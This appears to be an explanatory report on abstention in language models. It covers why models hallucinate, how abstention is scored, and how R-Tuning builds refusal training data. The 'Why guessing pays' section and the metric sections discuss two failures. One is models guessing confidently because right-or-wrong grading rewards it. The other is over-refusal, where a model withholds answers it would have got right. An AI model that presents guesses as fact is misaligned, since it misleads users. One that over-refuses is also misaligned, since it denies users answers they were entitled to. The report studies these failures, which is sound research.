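# Teaching language models to abstain: refusal-aware fine-tuning and collaboration between models

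## What does it mean for a language model to abstain?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers set by training. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the same weights on a smaller set of examples so that the model answers questions and follows instructions. All training after pretraining is called post-training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical post-training sequence, in which the model learns first from sample answers, then from people's preferences between answers, and then from a reward for answers that a program can verify.

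A pretrained model holds many facts in its weights, which researchers call parametric knowledge. Each mention of a fact in the training text shifts the weights a little, and after enough mentions the model can output the fact without looking it up. Drawing on earlier work, *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) attributes almost all of this knowledge to pretraining, while fine-tuning mostly teaches the format of an answer.

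A hallucination is a false answer that a model presents as true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Mistakes of this kind would occur even if the training text contained no errors. Spelling follows patterns that a model can pick up from other words, whereas nothing about one person's birthday helps to predict another's. For facts of this patternless sort, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound. It applies to a pretrained model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, and up to small correction terms it is

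hallucination rate ≥ share of training facts that appear exactly once.

If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, the pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen. Capital cities appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

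The bound does not make hallucination inevitable once post-training begins. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a table and outputs "I don't know" for everything else never hallucinates, though it would be close to useless as a general assistant.

### Four reasons not to answer

Abstention means declining to answer a question because the answer would probably be wrong or because the question has no answer. A refusal is the wording that does this, such as "I don't know". Studies define abstention slightly differently. Kirichenko and colleagues count any response that holds back from a direct answer, including one that states caveats or answers only part of the question. In their survey of the field, *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) separately classify replies that decline but then offer a guess as partial abstention. Abstention rates from two studies may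 therefore not measure quite the same thing.

The reasons for abstaining vary more than the wording. Wen and colleagues give the example "What is Christoph Schlingensief's occupation?" He was a German film and theatre director, but a model whose training data mentioned him only a few times may be unable to answer, while another model may answer correctly. Whether to abstain here therefore depends on the model as well as the question.

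"What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" is another matter, since no person or model could know.

Sometimes the problem is the question itself. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. A question can also rest on a false premise. "When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" has no correct answer because she won only two. In these cases, asking for the weight or correcting the premise is more useful than just saying "I don't know."

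Finally, a model may decline to answer "How can I make a nerve agent at home?" because an answer could cause harm, even if the model could answer accurately. This is safety refusal, a separate behaviour with its own training methods and tests, and this report does not discuss it further.

Wen and colleagues describe all these cases with three scores, each from 0 to 1. The first, *a*(*x*), measures how answerable the question *x* is. The second, *c*(*x*, *y*), measures the system's confidence in its draft answer *y*, and the third, *h*, measures how well the question and answer agree with human values. The system abstains if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. For cases in between, the designer chooses a rule for combining the scores. A missing fact lowers *c*, a defective or unanswerable question lowers *a*, and a dangerous request lowers *h*. Most work on refusal-aware fine-tuning and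 on collaboration between models concerns *c*.

A model that handles one case well may handle others poorly. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models did fairly well on questions whose answer nobody knows but struggled with missing details, false premises and matters of opinion. On questions that called for abstention, their abstention rates ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknowable answers to nearly zero on one set of medical questions.

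### When should a model abstain?

In the missing-fact case, "the model doesn't know" can be defined in several ways, and *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three. On the data reading, a model should abstain when its training text lacked the fact or took it from unreliable sources. On the modelling reading, it should abstain when its weights do not encode the fact and it cannot infer the fact from what they do encode. On the usage reading, it should abstain when the answer it would give is wrong.

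Feng and colleagues adopt the usage reading, on the grounds that people deal with a model's text and never with its weights or training data. Most studies do the same, surely in part because it is convenient. Developers seldom publish their training data, and there is no agreed test for whether a fact is in the weights. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that models hold but do not express, begins by noting that the literature has no well-defined notion of knowledge for language models. The usage reading needs only a question, a reference answer and the model's output. Feng and colleagues have the model answer each question, taking the most probable next token at every step, and compare the result with the reference. If the two match, they count the question as one the model should have answered.

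In this literature, a "known" question is usually one that a given model answers correctly when tested under some stated rule, and the other questions are "unknown". A different rule can move a question from one group to the other. Zhang and colleagues sort their training questions this way, by comparing the model's prediction with the correct answer, although they describe the result as a boundary of parametric knowledge.

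The usage reading leaves out why an answer is wrong. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) show in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* that the reason matters. They asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each trivia question six times. If the correct answer never appeared, they classed the fact as missing. If it appeared all six times, they classed the model as having the fact, then asked again with a different prompt. The models now answered between 4% and 24% of these questions incorrectly. The higher figures came from prompts that opened with false question-answer pairs, but even a prompt that asked for factual and precise answers led to errors, though it also contained one worked example where the original had three. Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the original prompt and the Arctic fox under the one that asked for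 precision.

Prompting also affects the two kinds of error differently. When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text, the models recovered between 9% and 51% of the answers they had previously got right, depending on the model and the prompt. Where the model had lacked the fact, the same instruction never corrected more than about 3% of the errors. A model that lacks the fact should abstain or consult a source, while one that has the fact but answers wrongly might do better with another attempt. Under the usage reading, applied to a single output, the model should abstain in both cases.

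In stronger models the gap between having a fact and producing it can be wide. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. To test whether a model encoded a fact, they showed it the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and had it supply the rest or answer a question at that point. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. Failure on any one of the four questions counted against the fact, so the failure rate on single questions is lower. Even so, these systems would abstain on hardly any of the facts under the modelling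 reading and on many more under the usage reading. Letting the models reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but could not directly recall, so even the usage reading can give different verdicts on the same model, depending on how long it reasons before answering.

*Inside-Out* gives evidence of a similar gap. Across three models, a method that scored candidate answers from the model's internal states ranked them more accurately than any method that relied on what the model expresses, with an average relative improvement of 40%.

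The usage reading can also overstate what a model knows, because it counts a question as known even when the model guessed the answer. A model that guesses at random on multiple-choice questions with four options is right about a quarter of the time.

Some questions fit the usage reading badly. An ambiguous question has several defensible answers and no single reference answer to check against. Feng and colleagues treat such questions separately and set abstention as the target for all of them. They do the same with multiple-choice questions about elections held in 2023, for models whose training text ends earlier. Those questions have correct answers, and a model could guess some of them correctly. Requiring it to abstain on every one therefore relies on the data reading again.

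### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model could tell exactly how likely each of its answers was to be right. Ordinary grading would still give it no reason to abstain. Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score zero. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, then

expected score for answering = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*,

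expected score for abstaining = 0.

Under right-or-wrong grading, a model with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly earns 0.2 points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining. Over a hundred such questions, always guessing earns about 20 points and produces about 80 false statements, while always abstaining produces neither. Guessing has the higher expected score unless the chance of being right is exactly zero, in which case the two tie. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever a test-taker believes about the correct answer. They compare the model to a student taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

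This matters because developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and model versions, so whatever raises the scores tends to be kept. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its rubric may rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

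*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it gave more than three times as many false answers as GPT-5-mini.

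The same incentive also discourages methods that reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues had four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also lost accuracy, because some of the answers they withheld were correct. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 37% to 34%. Abstaining on a question that the model would have answered correctly is called over-refusal. Over-refusal lowers accuracy, but abstaining instead of giving a wrong answer doesn't raise it. If a grading scheme subtracts points for wrong answers, avoiding them improves the score.

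These results show what the scores reward, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from benchmark scores, because the experiments vary the instructions and the scoring without training a model under each scheme. Zhang and colleagues point to another source, the fine-tuning data. An ordinary fine-tuning set pairs every question with an answer, even when the model lacks the fact, and so trains the model to answer regardless. If the examples never include "I don't know", the model is unlikely to produce it.

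### Two families of methods

Refusal-aware fine-tuning changes those examples. Developers test a model on questions with reference answers, label the ones it gets wrong as uncertain or pair them with a refusal, and train it further on the result. R-Tuning is an early example. This training changes the model's weights, whereas collaboration-based abstention usually does not. In collaboration, one model proposes an answer, other models (or the same model in another role) criticise it or argue against it, and the outcome determines whether the user sees the answer. Feng and colleagues' COOPERATE and COMPETE procedures use only prompts. Collaboration is "post-training" only in the sense that people apply it to a finished model, so Wen and colleagues classify it under inference, the stage at which a model is in use. They put fine-tuning under an earlier stage that they call alignment.

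Fine-tuning requires the ability to change a model's weights, and most of the computation it adds happens once, before the model goes into use. Collaboration also works with models that users can only prompt, but it adds several model calls to every question. Feng and colleagues expect the extra computation to be modest when a few models of 7 billion parameters check the answers of one with hundreds of billions.

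## How is good abstention measured?

A system that abstains on every question never gives a false answer, and a system that answers every question never withholds a correct one. A measure of abstention therefore has to count both kinds of loss. Feng and colleagues sort questions into four outcomes, depending on whether the system answered and whether its answer was right, or would have been right had the system given it:

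| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | A | C |
| Abstained | B | D |

B is the number of over-refusals and C the number of hallucinations. If a model judged its own answers perfectly, B and C would both be zero. The total number of questions is *N* = A + B + C + D.

Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all. System X shows the user every answer. Systems Y and Z use the same model but abstain by different rules:

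| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (answered, right) | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| B (abstained, would have been right) | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| C (answered, wrong) | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| D (abstained, would have been wrong) | 0 | 30 | 38 |

Y gives up 10 correct answers to avoid 30 false ones. Z avoids another 8 false answers but gives up another 20 correct ones. Whether Z is better than Y depends on the measure.

### The common measures

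Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Both measures come from older work on classifiers that can decline to classify. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, point out that selective risk is undefined for a system that always abstains, because there are no answers to divide by.

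Feng and colleagues report four other measures. Reliable accuracy is the share of given answers that are right, or one minus the selective risk. Effective reliability subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides by the number of questions. Abstain accuracy is the share of questions on which the system made the right choice, either answering correctly or withholding an error. Abstain F1 looks only at the abstentions. Its precision, D/(B + D), is the share of abstentions that avoided an error, and its recall, D/(C + D), is the share of potential errors that the system avoided. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to the formula in this table:

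| Measure | Formula | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | (A + C)/*N* | 100% | 60% | 32% |
| Selective risk | C/(A + C) | 40% | 16.7% | 6.25% |
| Reliable accuracy | A/(A + C) | 60% | 83.3% | 93.75% |
| Effective reliability | (A − C)/*N* | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Abstain accuracy | (A + D)/*N* | 60% | 80% | 68% |
| Abstain F1 | 2D/(2D + B + C) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Z comes first on reliable accuracy, and Y on effective reliability, abstain accuracy and F1.

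The same split appears in Feng and colleagues' results. With ChatGPT on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, their COMPETE procedure reached a reliable accuracy of 94.7%. A simpler method, which samples several answers and abstains unless enough of them agree, reached 76.6%. But the simpler method had the higher effective reliability, 0.424 compared with 0.306 for COMPETE. These figures imply that COMPETE answered about a third of the questions and the simpler method about four fifths. Feng and colleagues report that their procedures did best in 9 of 12 settings, as measured by reliable accuracy.

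Abstain accuracy has a different weakness, which is that it favours weaker models. It equals effective reliability plus (C + D)/*N*, the share of questions that the model would get wrong if it answered everything. That share is the same for systems built on the same answers, such as X, Y and Z, so the two measures always rank them in the same order. But it varies between different models, and it adds more to a weaker model's score. A model that would get every question wrong and always abstains has an abstain accuracy of 100%. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, on a hard set of questions called Knowledge Crosswords, Mistral-7B with the sample-and-agree method had an abstain accuracy of 79%, although only 21% of the answers it gave were right. Its abstain accuracy was high because it abstained on most questions and would have got most of those wrong.

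All of these counts also depend on how answers are marked. Terven and colleagues accept an answer only if it matches a listed reference answer after some text cleanup, so they count a valid answer as an error if it isn't on the list.

### Ranking answers by confidence

R-Tuning, the refusal-aware fine-tuning method from the previous section, needs a further measure because its models give an answer and then state whether they are sure of it. Zhang and colleagues combine the probability of the "sure" statement with the probability of the answer into one confidence value, and rank all the answers from most to least confident. For each *k*, they compute

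precision *P*(*k*) = correct answers among the top *k* ÷ *k*,

recall *R*(*k*) = correct answers among the top *k* ÷ all correct answers.

The average precision score adds up the precision at each position in the list of answers, weighted by the increase in recall there. Recall increases only at correct answers, so the score, as usually calculated, is the mean precision at those answers.

If four answers are ranked by confidence and three are right, accuracy is 75% wherever the wrong one falls. If the wrong answer comes last, the precision at each correct answer is 1, so the score is 1. If it comes first, the precisions are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and the score is their average, about 0.64. The score therefore shows whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, but it also rises with accuracy, because a list with fewer wrong answers has higher precision throughout.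 It doesn't determine how confident a model should be before it answers.

### Forcing an answer after a refusal

Researchers cannot tell from a reply of "I don't know" whether the question belongs in B or D. With many abstention methods, the model drafts an answer first and a separate step decides whether to show it, so researchers can grade the draft. But a model fine-tuned to refuse may not produce a draft to grade.

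One substitute for the answer a model withheld is the answer it gave before fine-tuning. But fine-tuning can change which questions a model gets right, so the old answer may be a poor guide to what the fine-tuned model would have said. The alternative is to ask the fine-tuned model again without letting it refuse.

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, take this second route. In the first pass, the model may answer or refuse. In the second, they repeat only the refused questions, with instructions always to answer and worked examples that never refuse, and they count any remaining refusal as wrong. The right answers from this pass give B and the wrong ones give D. Forcing an answer might make the model less accurate, so Pan and colleagues compared prompts and found that the model was either right under both or wrong under both on more than 90% of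 questions. This is reassuring but incomplete, because the comparison covers only questions that the model answered under both prompts.

Pan and colleagues use the two passes to estimate their Refusal Index. They assume that for each question the model has a probability of refusing and a probability of being wrong if it answers. The index is Spearman's rank correlation between these two probabilities. It is 1 if, of any two questions, the model is more likely to refuse the one it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if refusals are unrelated to errors.

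With one refusal decision and one answer per question, nobody can observe these probabilities directly. Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation with a statistical model known as a Gaussian copula:

1. Each question has two hidden scores, both normally distributed, with correlation *ρ*. The model refuses if one score exceeds a cut-off, and is wrong if the other exceeds a second cut-off.
2. The share of questions refused, (B + D)/*N*, and the share wrong when the model must answer, (C + D)/*N*, fix the two cut-offs.
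3. The estimate of *ρ* is the value that makes the observed counts of A, B, C and D most probable.
4. The Refusal Index is (6/*π*) × arcsin(*ρ*/2).

In the example, this gives about 0.78 for Y and 0.76 for Z. By this measure the two systems are almost equally good at choosing which questions to refuse, and they differ mainly in how many they refuse. X never refuses, so its counts contain no information about the correlation.

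A measure of this kind should hardly change when a prompt merely makes a model more cautious. Pan and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. Across five models, the standard deviation of the index averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 19% for reliable accuracy, although the index varied more for Gemma-3-12B, at 23%. Across models, the index also had a correlation of 0.85 with a more computationally intensive test that repeats every question 100 times to measure how often the model refuses.

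Pan and colleagues then compared 16 models on SimpleQA. The index ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so all the models were far from 1. Greater knowledge did not reliably help, and accuracy accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between models. GPT-4.1 answered 34% of the questions correctly and refused 6%, with an index of 0.28. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 9% correctly and refused 85%, with an index of 0.52.

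The developer mattered more. Both Claude models and most of the Qwen models scored higher than their accuracy would predict, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models scored lower. Pan and colleagues suggest that differences in training caused this. That is plausible, but they tested only two models from several of these families, all released by 2025. At least one estimate is also doubtful, because Gemma-3-12B's value of 0.25 lies outside its published 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.19.

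For five openly available models, the index averaged 0.48 on questions about Wikipedia facts asked without documents. When documents were supplied with the question, it averaged 0.56 if they supported a false statement, such as that water freezes at 100°C. It fell to 0.32 if they lacked the answer and to 0.24 if they contradicted each other. Models that abstain fairly well when answering from memory can evidently do much worse when given documents that don't help.

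The index needs about 25% more questions than reliable accuracy to give an equally stable estimate. Its model rankings agreed only moderately across eight test settings, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and random rankings score 0.25. It also can't be used to choose between Y and Z, because it doesn't account for how often a system should refuse.

### Putting a price on errors

To settle that choice, someone has to decide how bad a false answer is. Terven and colleagues do this with a scoring rule that has one adjustable number *t*, between 0 and 1:

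- a correct answer scores 1 − *t*,
- a wrong answer scores −*t*,
- an abstention scores 0.

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is

*p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* = *p* − *t*.

Answering scores better on average than abstaining exactly when *p*, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than the answer threshold *t*. At *t* = 0.5, a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct answer gains. At *t* = 0.9, it loses nine times as many, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues likewise argue for explicit penalties for errors. The scoring rule can also serve as a reward in training.

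Over the 100 questions, the three systems earn these totals:

| Answer threshold | X | Y | Z | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 0 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| *t* = 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| *t* = 0.9 | −30 | −4 | 1.2 | 0 |

At *t* = 0 the rule is ordinary accuracy, and X scores highest because it never abstains. A system's total is A − *t*(A + C), which puts X in the lead up to *t* = 0.25, Y from there to about 0.71, and Z from there to about 0.94. Above that, abstaining on every question scores best. A quiz app might reasonably use a low threshold, but a service that gives drug doses would need a high one.

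The last column matters because a system can improve on its rivals and still do more harm than good. Divided by the number of questions, the total equals

coverage × (1 − selective risk − *t*),

which is positive only if the share of given answers that are right exceeds *t*. Terven and colleagues found a case of this on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions. They trained a component to decide which of a model's answers to release. It scored better than a simpler confidence filter but worse than always abstaining.

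The rule also shows how the other measures weigh errors against correct answers. Effective reliability is exactly twice the score per question at *t* = 0.5, so one error cancels one correct answer. For systems that share the same underlying answers, abstain accuracy gives errors the same weight. So do the confidence cut-offs that Feng and colleagues set for several methods, which minimise B + C on a separate set of questions. Using such a cut-off where errors are especially harmful will release too many answers. Reliable accuracy does not penalise withholding a correct answer, so a system that answers a single question correctly and refuses the other 99 scores 100%. In the ChatGPT comparison above, COMPETE's extra caution is worthwhile only if the answer threshold is above about 0.63.

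### A price taken from the starting model

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, wanted a single number for comparing models before and after refusal-aware fine-tuning, without any setting to choose. They propose the Truthful Helpfulness Score. Each model is a point on a graph, with the share of all questions it answers correctly on one axis and the share it answers wrongly on the other. Let the starting model be at (*c*₀, *w*₀) and the trained model at (*c*₁, *w*₁). The score is the cross product of these two vectors, divided by the cross product for a perfect model at (1, 0):

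score = (*c*₁*w*₀ − *w*₁*c*₀) ÷ (1 × *w*₀ − 0 × *c*₀) = *c*₁ − *w*₁ × (*c*₀/*w*₀).

The score is the new correct rate minus *c*₀/*w*₀ times the new error rate. The starting model and a model that refuses everything both score 0.

This measure is the earlier scoring rule with the threshold *t* already chosen. Dividing that rule's score by 1 − *t* gives the correct rate minus *t*/(1 − *t*) times the error rate. If the starting model answers every question, the two measures penalize errors equally when *t* equals that model's accuracy. With X as the starting model, *t* is 0.6 and each error cancels out 1.5 correct answers. Y then scores 0.35 and Z scores 0.27.

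The score therefore does weigh errors against correct answers, but the weight is set by the starting model rather than by the people who will use the answers. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, this weight varies tenfold. Llama 3 8B starts with 80.6% right and 19.5% wrong on ARC-c, a set of school science questions, so one error counts as much as 4.1 correct answers. For Llama 2 7B on a set of harder factual questions, one error counts as much as 0.41 correct answers. This difference does not reflect how harmful a false answer would be.

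The choice of metric can change which model looks better. On ARC-c, an ordinary refusal-trained version of Llama 3 8B got 79.4% right and 16.2% wrong. A version trained with CRaFT, Zhu and colleagues' method, got 74.1% right and 12.7% wrong, which is 5.3 points fewer correct answers and 3.5 points fewer errors. The CRaFT version has a higher Truthful Helpfulness Score (21.4 versus 12.2) but slightly lower effective reliability (0.614 versus 0.632). It is the better choice here only for users whose answer threshold, the lowest chance of being right at which they would want an answer, is above about 0.6.

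Zhu and colleagues justify the new score partly by criticizing other measures, but some of that criticism is wrong. They imagine a starting model that gets 50 of 100 answers right and 50 wrong, and two trained versions of it. M1 gets 30 right and 20 wrong. M2 gets 30 right and 15 wrong, so it is clearly better. They report that all four of Feng and colleagues' measures nevertheless rank M1 higher, with reliable accuracy of 0.80 for M1 and 0.78 for M2, and effective reliability of 0.30 and 0.25. But the published formulas give 0.60 and 0.67 for reliable accuracy and 0.10 and 0.15 for effective reliability, so both measures rank M2 higher.

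The appendix by Zhu and colleagues explains the difference. It records how the starting model did on the questions that each trained model answered. M1 answered 50 questions, and the starting model had been right on 40 of them, which gives the reported 0.80. Zhu and colleagues therefore scored M1 and M2 on the starting model's answers. They scored M4, an imagined model that gets all 100 questions right, on its own answers and reported a reliable accuracy of 1. The method used for M1 would give M4 0.5.

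We can compare M1 and M2 on abstain accuracy and F1 only if we know how they would have answered the questions they refused, which the example does not specify. If training did not change which of those answers would be right, M1 and M2 tie on both measures.

Other parts of the criticism are sound. Reliable accuracy and abstain accuracy both give M3 and M4 a perfect 1, though M4 is clearly more useful. M3 gets 50 questions right and refuses the 50 it would get wrong. The formula for Rely, an earlier measure, does rank M1 above M2, at 0.550 against 0.548. Zhu and colleagues are also right that the starting model's answers are unreliable for judging a trained model, as their own calculation for M1 and M2 illustrates.

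### Where current models stand

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes abstention figures for many current models. Its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), tests factual recall without search tools or supplied documents. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

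The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has a net score and a "hallucination rate". The net score is effective reliability multiplied by 100, so it again prices an error at one correct answer. The hallucination rate is

C/(B + C + D),

the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer. (Partly correct answers count in the denominator only.)

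Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese news article from late October, reported a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. So when they lack the answer, some of the strongest models still guess more than half the time, while others almost always abstain.

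A model can have a high hallucination rate even when most of its answers are correct. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. The difference, about 12%, is the share of questions it answers wrongly. Its hallucination rate is still about 57%, because those wrong answers are divided by only the 21% of questions it doesn't answer correctly. A weaker model that got 20% right, got 20% wrong and abstained on the rest would have a rate of only 25%, even though it gave more false answers.

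A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, because C would be zero and B + D would be 100% of the questions. Low rates should therefore be read alongside accuracy. For example, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the benchmark, at 8%. A model that refused everything would get a net score of 0, which is 67 points below Claude Fable 5.2's score.

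## How is a refusal training set built?

To build a refusal training set, the developer has to find out which questions the model can answer correctly, and then choose what text to train it on for the ones it can't. That text could be a bare refusal, the correct answer followed by a warning, or an answer with the doubtful claims removed.

### R-Tuning, step by step

R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds its training set like this:

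1. The model answers every training question once, before any fine-tuning.
2. A program compares each answer with the reference. An open answer counts as right if the reference appears among its first few tokens. For a multiple-choice question, the program takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability.
3. Questions the model got right go into a certain set, and all others go into an uncertain set.
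4. Each question becomes a training text. It contains the question, the reference answer, and a follow-up that asks whether the model is sure it answered accurately from its internal knowledge. Texts from the certain set end with "I am sure" and those from the uncertain set with "I am unsure".
5. The developer fine-tunes the model on all of these texts.

One of the questions is "Which country is Georgi Parvanov a citizen of?" The training text gives Bulgaria as the answer whether the model replies "Bulgaria" or "Romania". It ends with "I am sure" if the model's reply was correct and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.

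Fine-tuning lowers the standard loss for language models,

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ log *P*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁),

where *T* is the number of tokens and *P* is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. With natural logarithms, a token that the model predicted with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one it predicted with probability 0.1 adds 2.3. Zhang and colleagues count only the tokens of the answer and the certainty phrase, so the model isn't trained to reproduce the questions.

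At test time the model writes its answer, a program adds the follow-up and the words "I am", and the model completes the sentence.

In the uncertain set, "I am unsure" always follows a correct answer, because the reference answer has replaced the model's own wrong one. The phrase marks questions the model got wrong before training, so the model can't learn when to use it by spotting errors in the answers. It has to pick up other signs, such as an obscure name in the question or a reference answer it found unlikely. An unlikely answer is of little use as a sign at test time, when the model has just chosen the answer itself.

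Zhang and colleagues measured the perplexity of the questions, which is higher when a model finds the text less predictable. Uncertain questions had a higher average perplexity than certain ones in 13 of 15 combinations of model and question set. For OpenLLaMA-3B on the exam questions of MMLU, the averages were 462 for uncertain questions and 33 for certain ones. This is some evidence that the labels reflect what the model is familiar with. It also means that a model could learn to write "I am unsure" after any unusual wording.

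### Padding and replacement

Zhang and colleagues call this layout padding because it keeps the answer and adds a phrase to it. They also tried replacement, which substitutes a refusal for the answer to every uncertain question and leaves the other answers unchanged. The refusals came from a list of 16 expressions, such as "It is impossible to know." When asked what field the physicist Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in, an ordinary fine-tuned model answered "Music", while the model trained with replacement said it did not know.

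Padding trains a model to answer every question and then add a statement of how certain it is. After training, the developer can choose how certain the model must be for users to see its answer, and can change that cut-off for a different use. Replacement builds the decision to answer or refuse into the weights, so changing the balance between answers and refusals requires new training data. It is simpler for the user, who gets either an answer or a refusal. Zhang and colleagues preferred padding because replacement discards correct answers that the model could learn from, and because a model trained with replacement never gives both an answer and a degree of certainty.

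Replacement can make a model withhold correct answers as well as false ones. LLaMA-13B trained with replacement answered 44% of the questions from ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and got 87% of those right. That amounts to 38% of all questions answered correctly and 6% answered wrongly. After ordinary fine-tuning, the same model answered every question and got 67% right and 33% wrong. Replacement therefore lost about one correct answer for every false one it avoided, and effective reliability, which weights the two equally, was 0.33 in both cases. The tradeoff was better on MMLU, where replacement lost about 19 correct answers per hundred questions and avoided about 39 false ones.

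Other researchers often use "R-Tuning" to mean replacement. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) adopted the method because it was already widely used, and set "I don't know" as the target for questions outside the model's knowledge. Two studies that report R-Tuning results may therefore have trained their models on quite different texts.

### Using certainty instead of correctness

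R-Tuning needs a reference answer to sort each question. Zhang and colleagues also tested an unsupervised variant, R-Tuning-U, that sorts by how much the model's answers vary. The model answers each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that lets it sometimes choose tokens other than the most probable one. If *p*ⱼ is the share of the ten samples that give answer *j*, the uncertainty of the question is the entropy

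*u* = −Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ.

The entropy of ten answers to a question ranges from 0, when all are identical, to ln 10 (about 2.3), when all are different. Zhang and colleagues rank the questions by entropy, then mark the higher-entropy half "I am unsure" and the rest "I am sure".

Suppose a model answers one question correctly seven times in ten and gives the same rival answer the other three times. The entropy is

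−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61.

Under the supervised rule, this question probably counts as certain, since a single answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Under the unsupervised rule, its label depends on the other questions. It falls in the unsure half if most of them have an entropy below 0.61, and in the sure half if most have an entropy above that.

A model that has absorbed a common misconception may give the same wrong answer to a question all ten times. The supervised rule labels the question unsure because it measures correctness, the share of sampled answers that match the reference. The unsupervised rule measures certainty, or how far the samples agree with one another. Here the entropy is 0, so it ranks the question among the most certain in the set. R-Tuning-U would then train the model on the right answer, which it never gave, followed by "I am sure".

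Another problem with splitting at the halfway point is that half the questions get the label "unsure" however much the model knows. A model that answers 95% of them correctly therefore gets as many unsure examples as one that answers 20% correctly. Zhang and colleagues name the reduced need for reference answers as an advantage of the variant, but this applies only to sorting the questions, because their padded texts still include the reference answer in both halves.

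### What R-Tuning achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained three models, OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, for one pass over about 5,600 ParaRel questions or 2,400 MMLU questions. They tested each model on subject areas included in training (in-domain) and on others that were not (out-of-domain). All three models are small and date from 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

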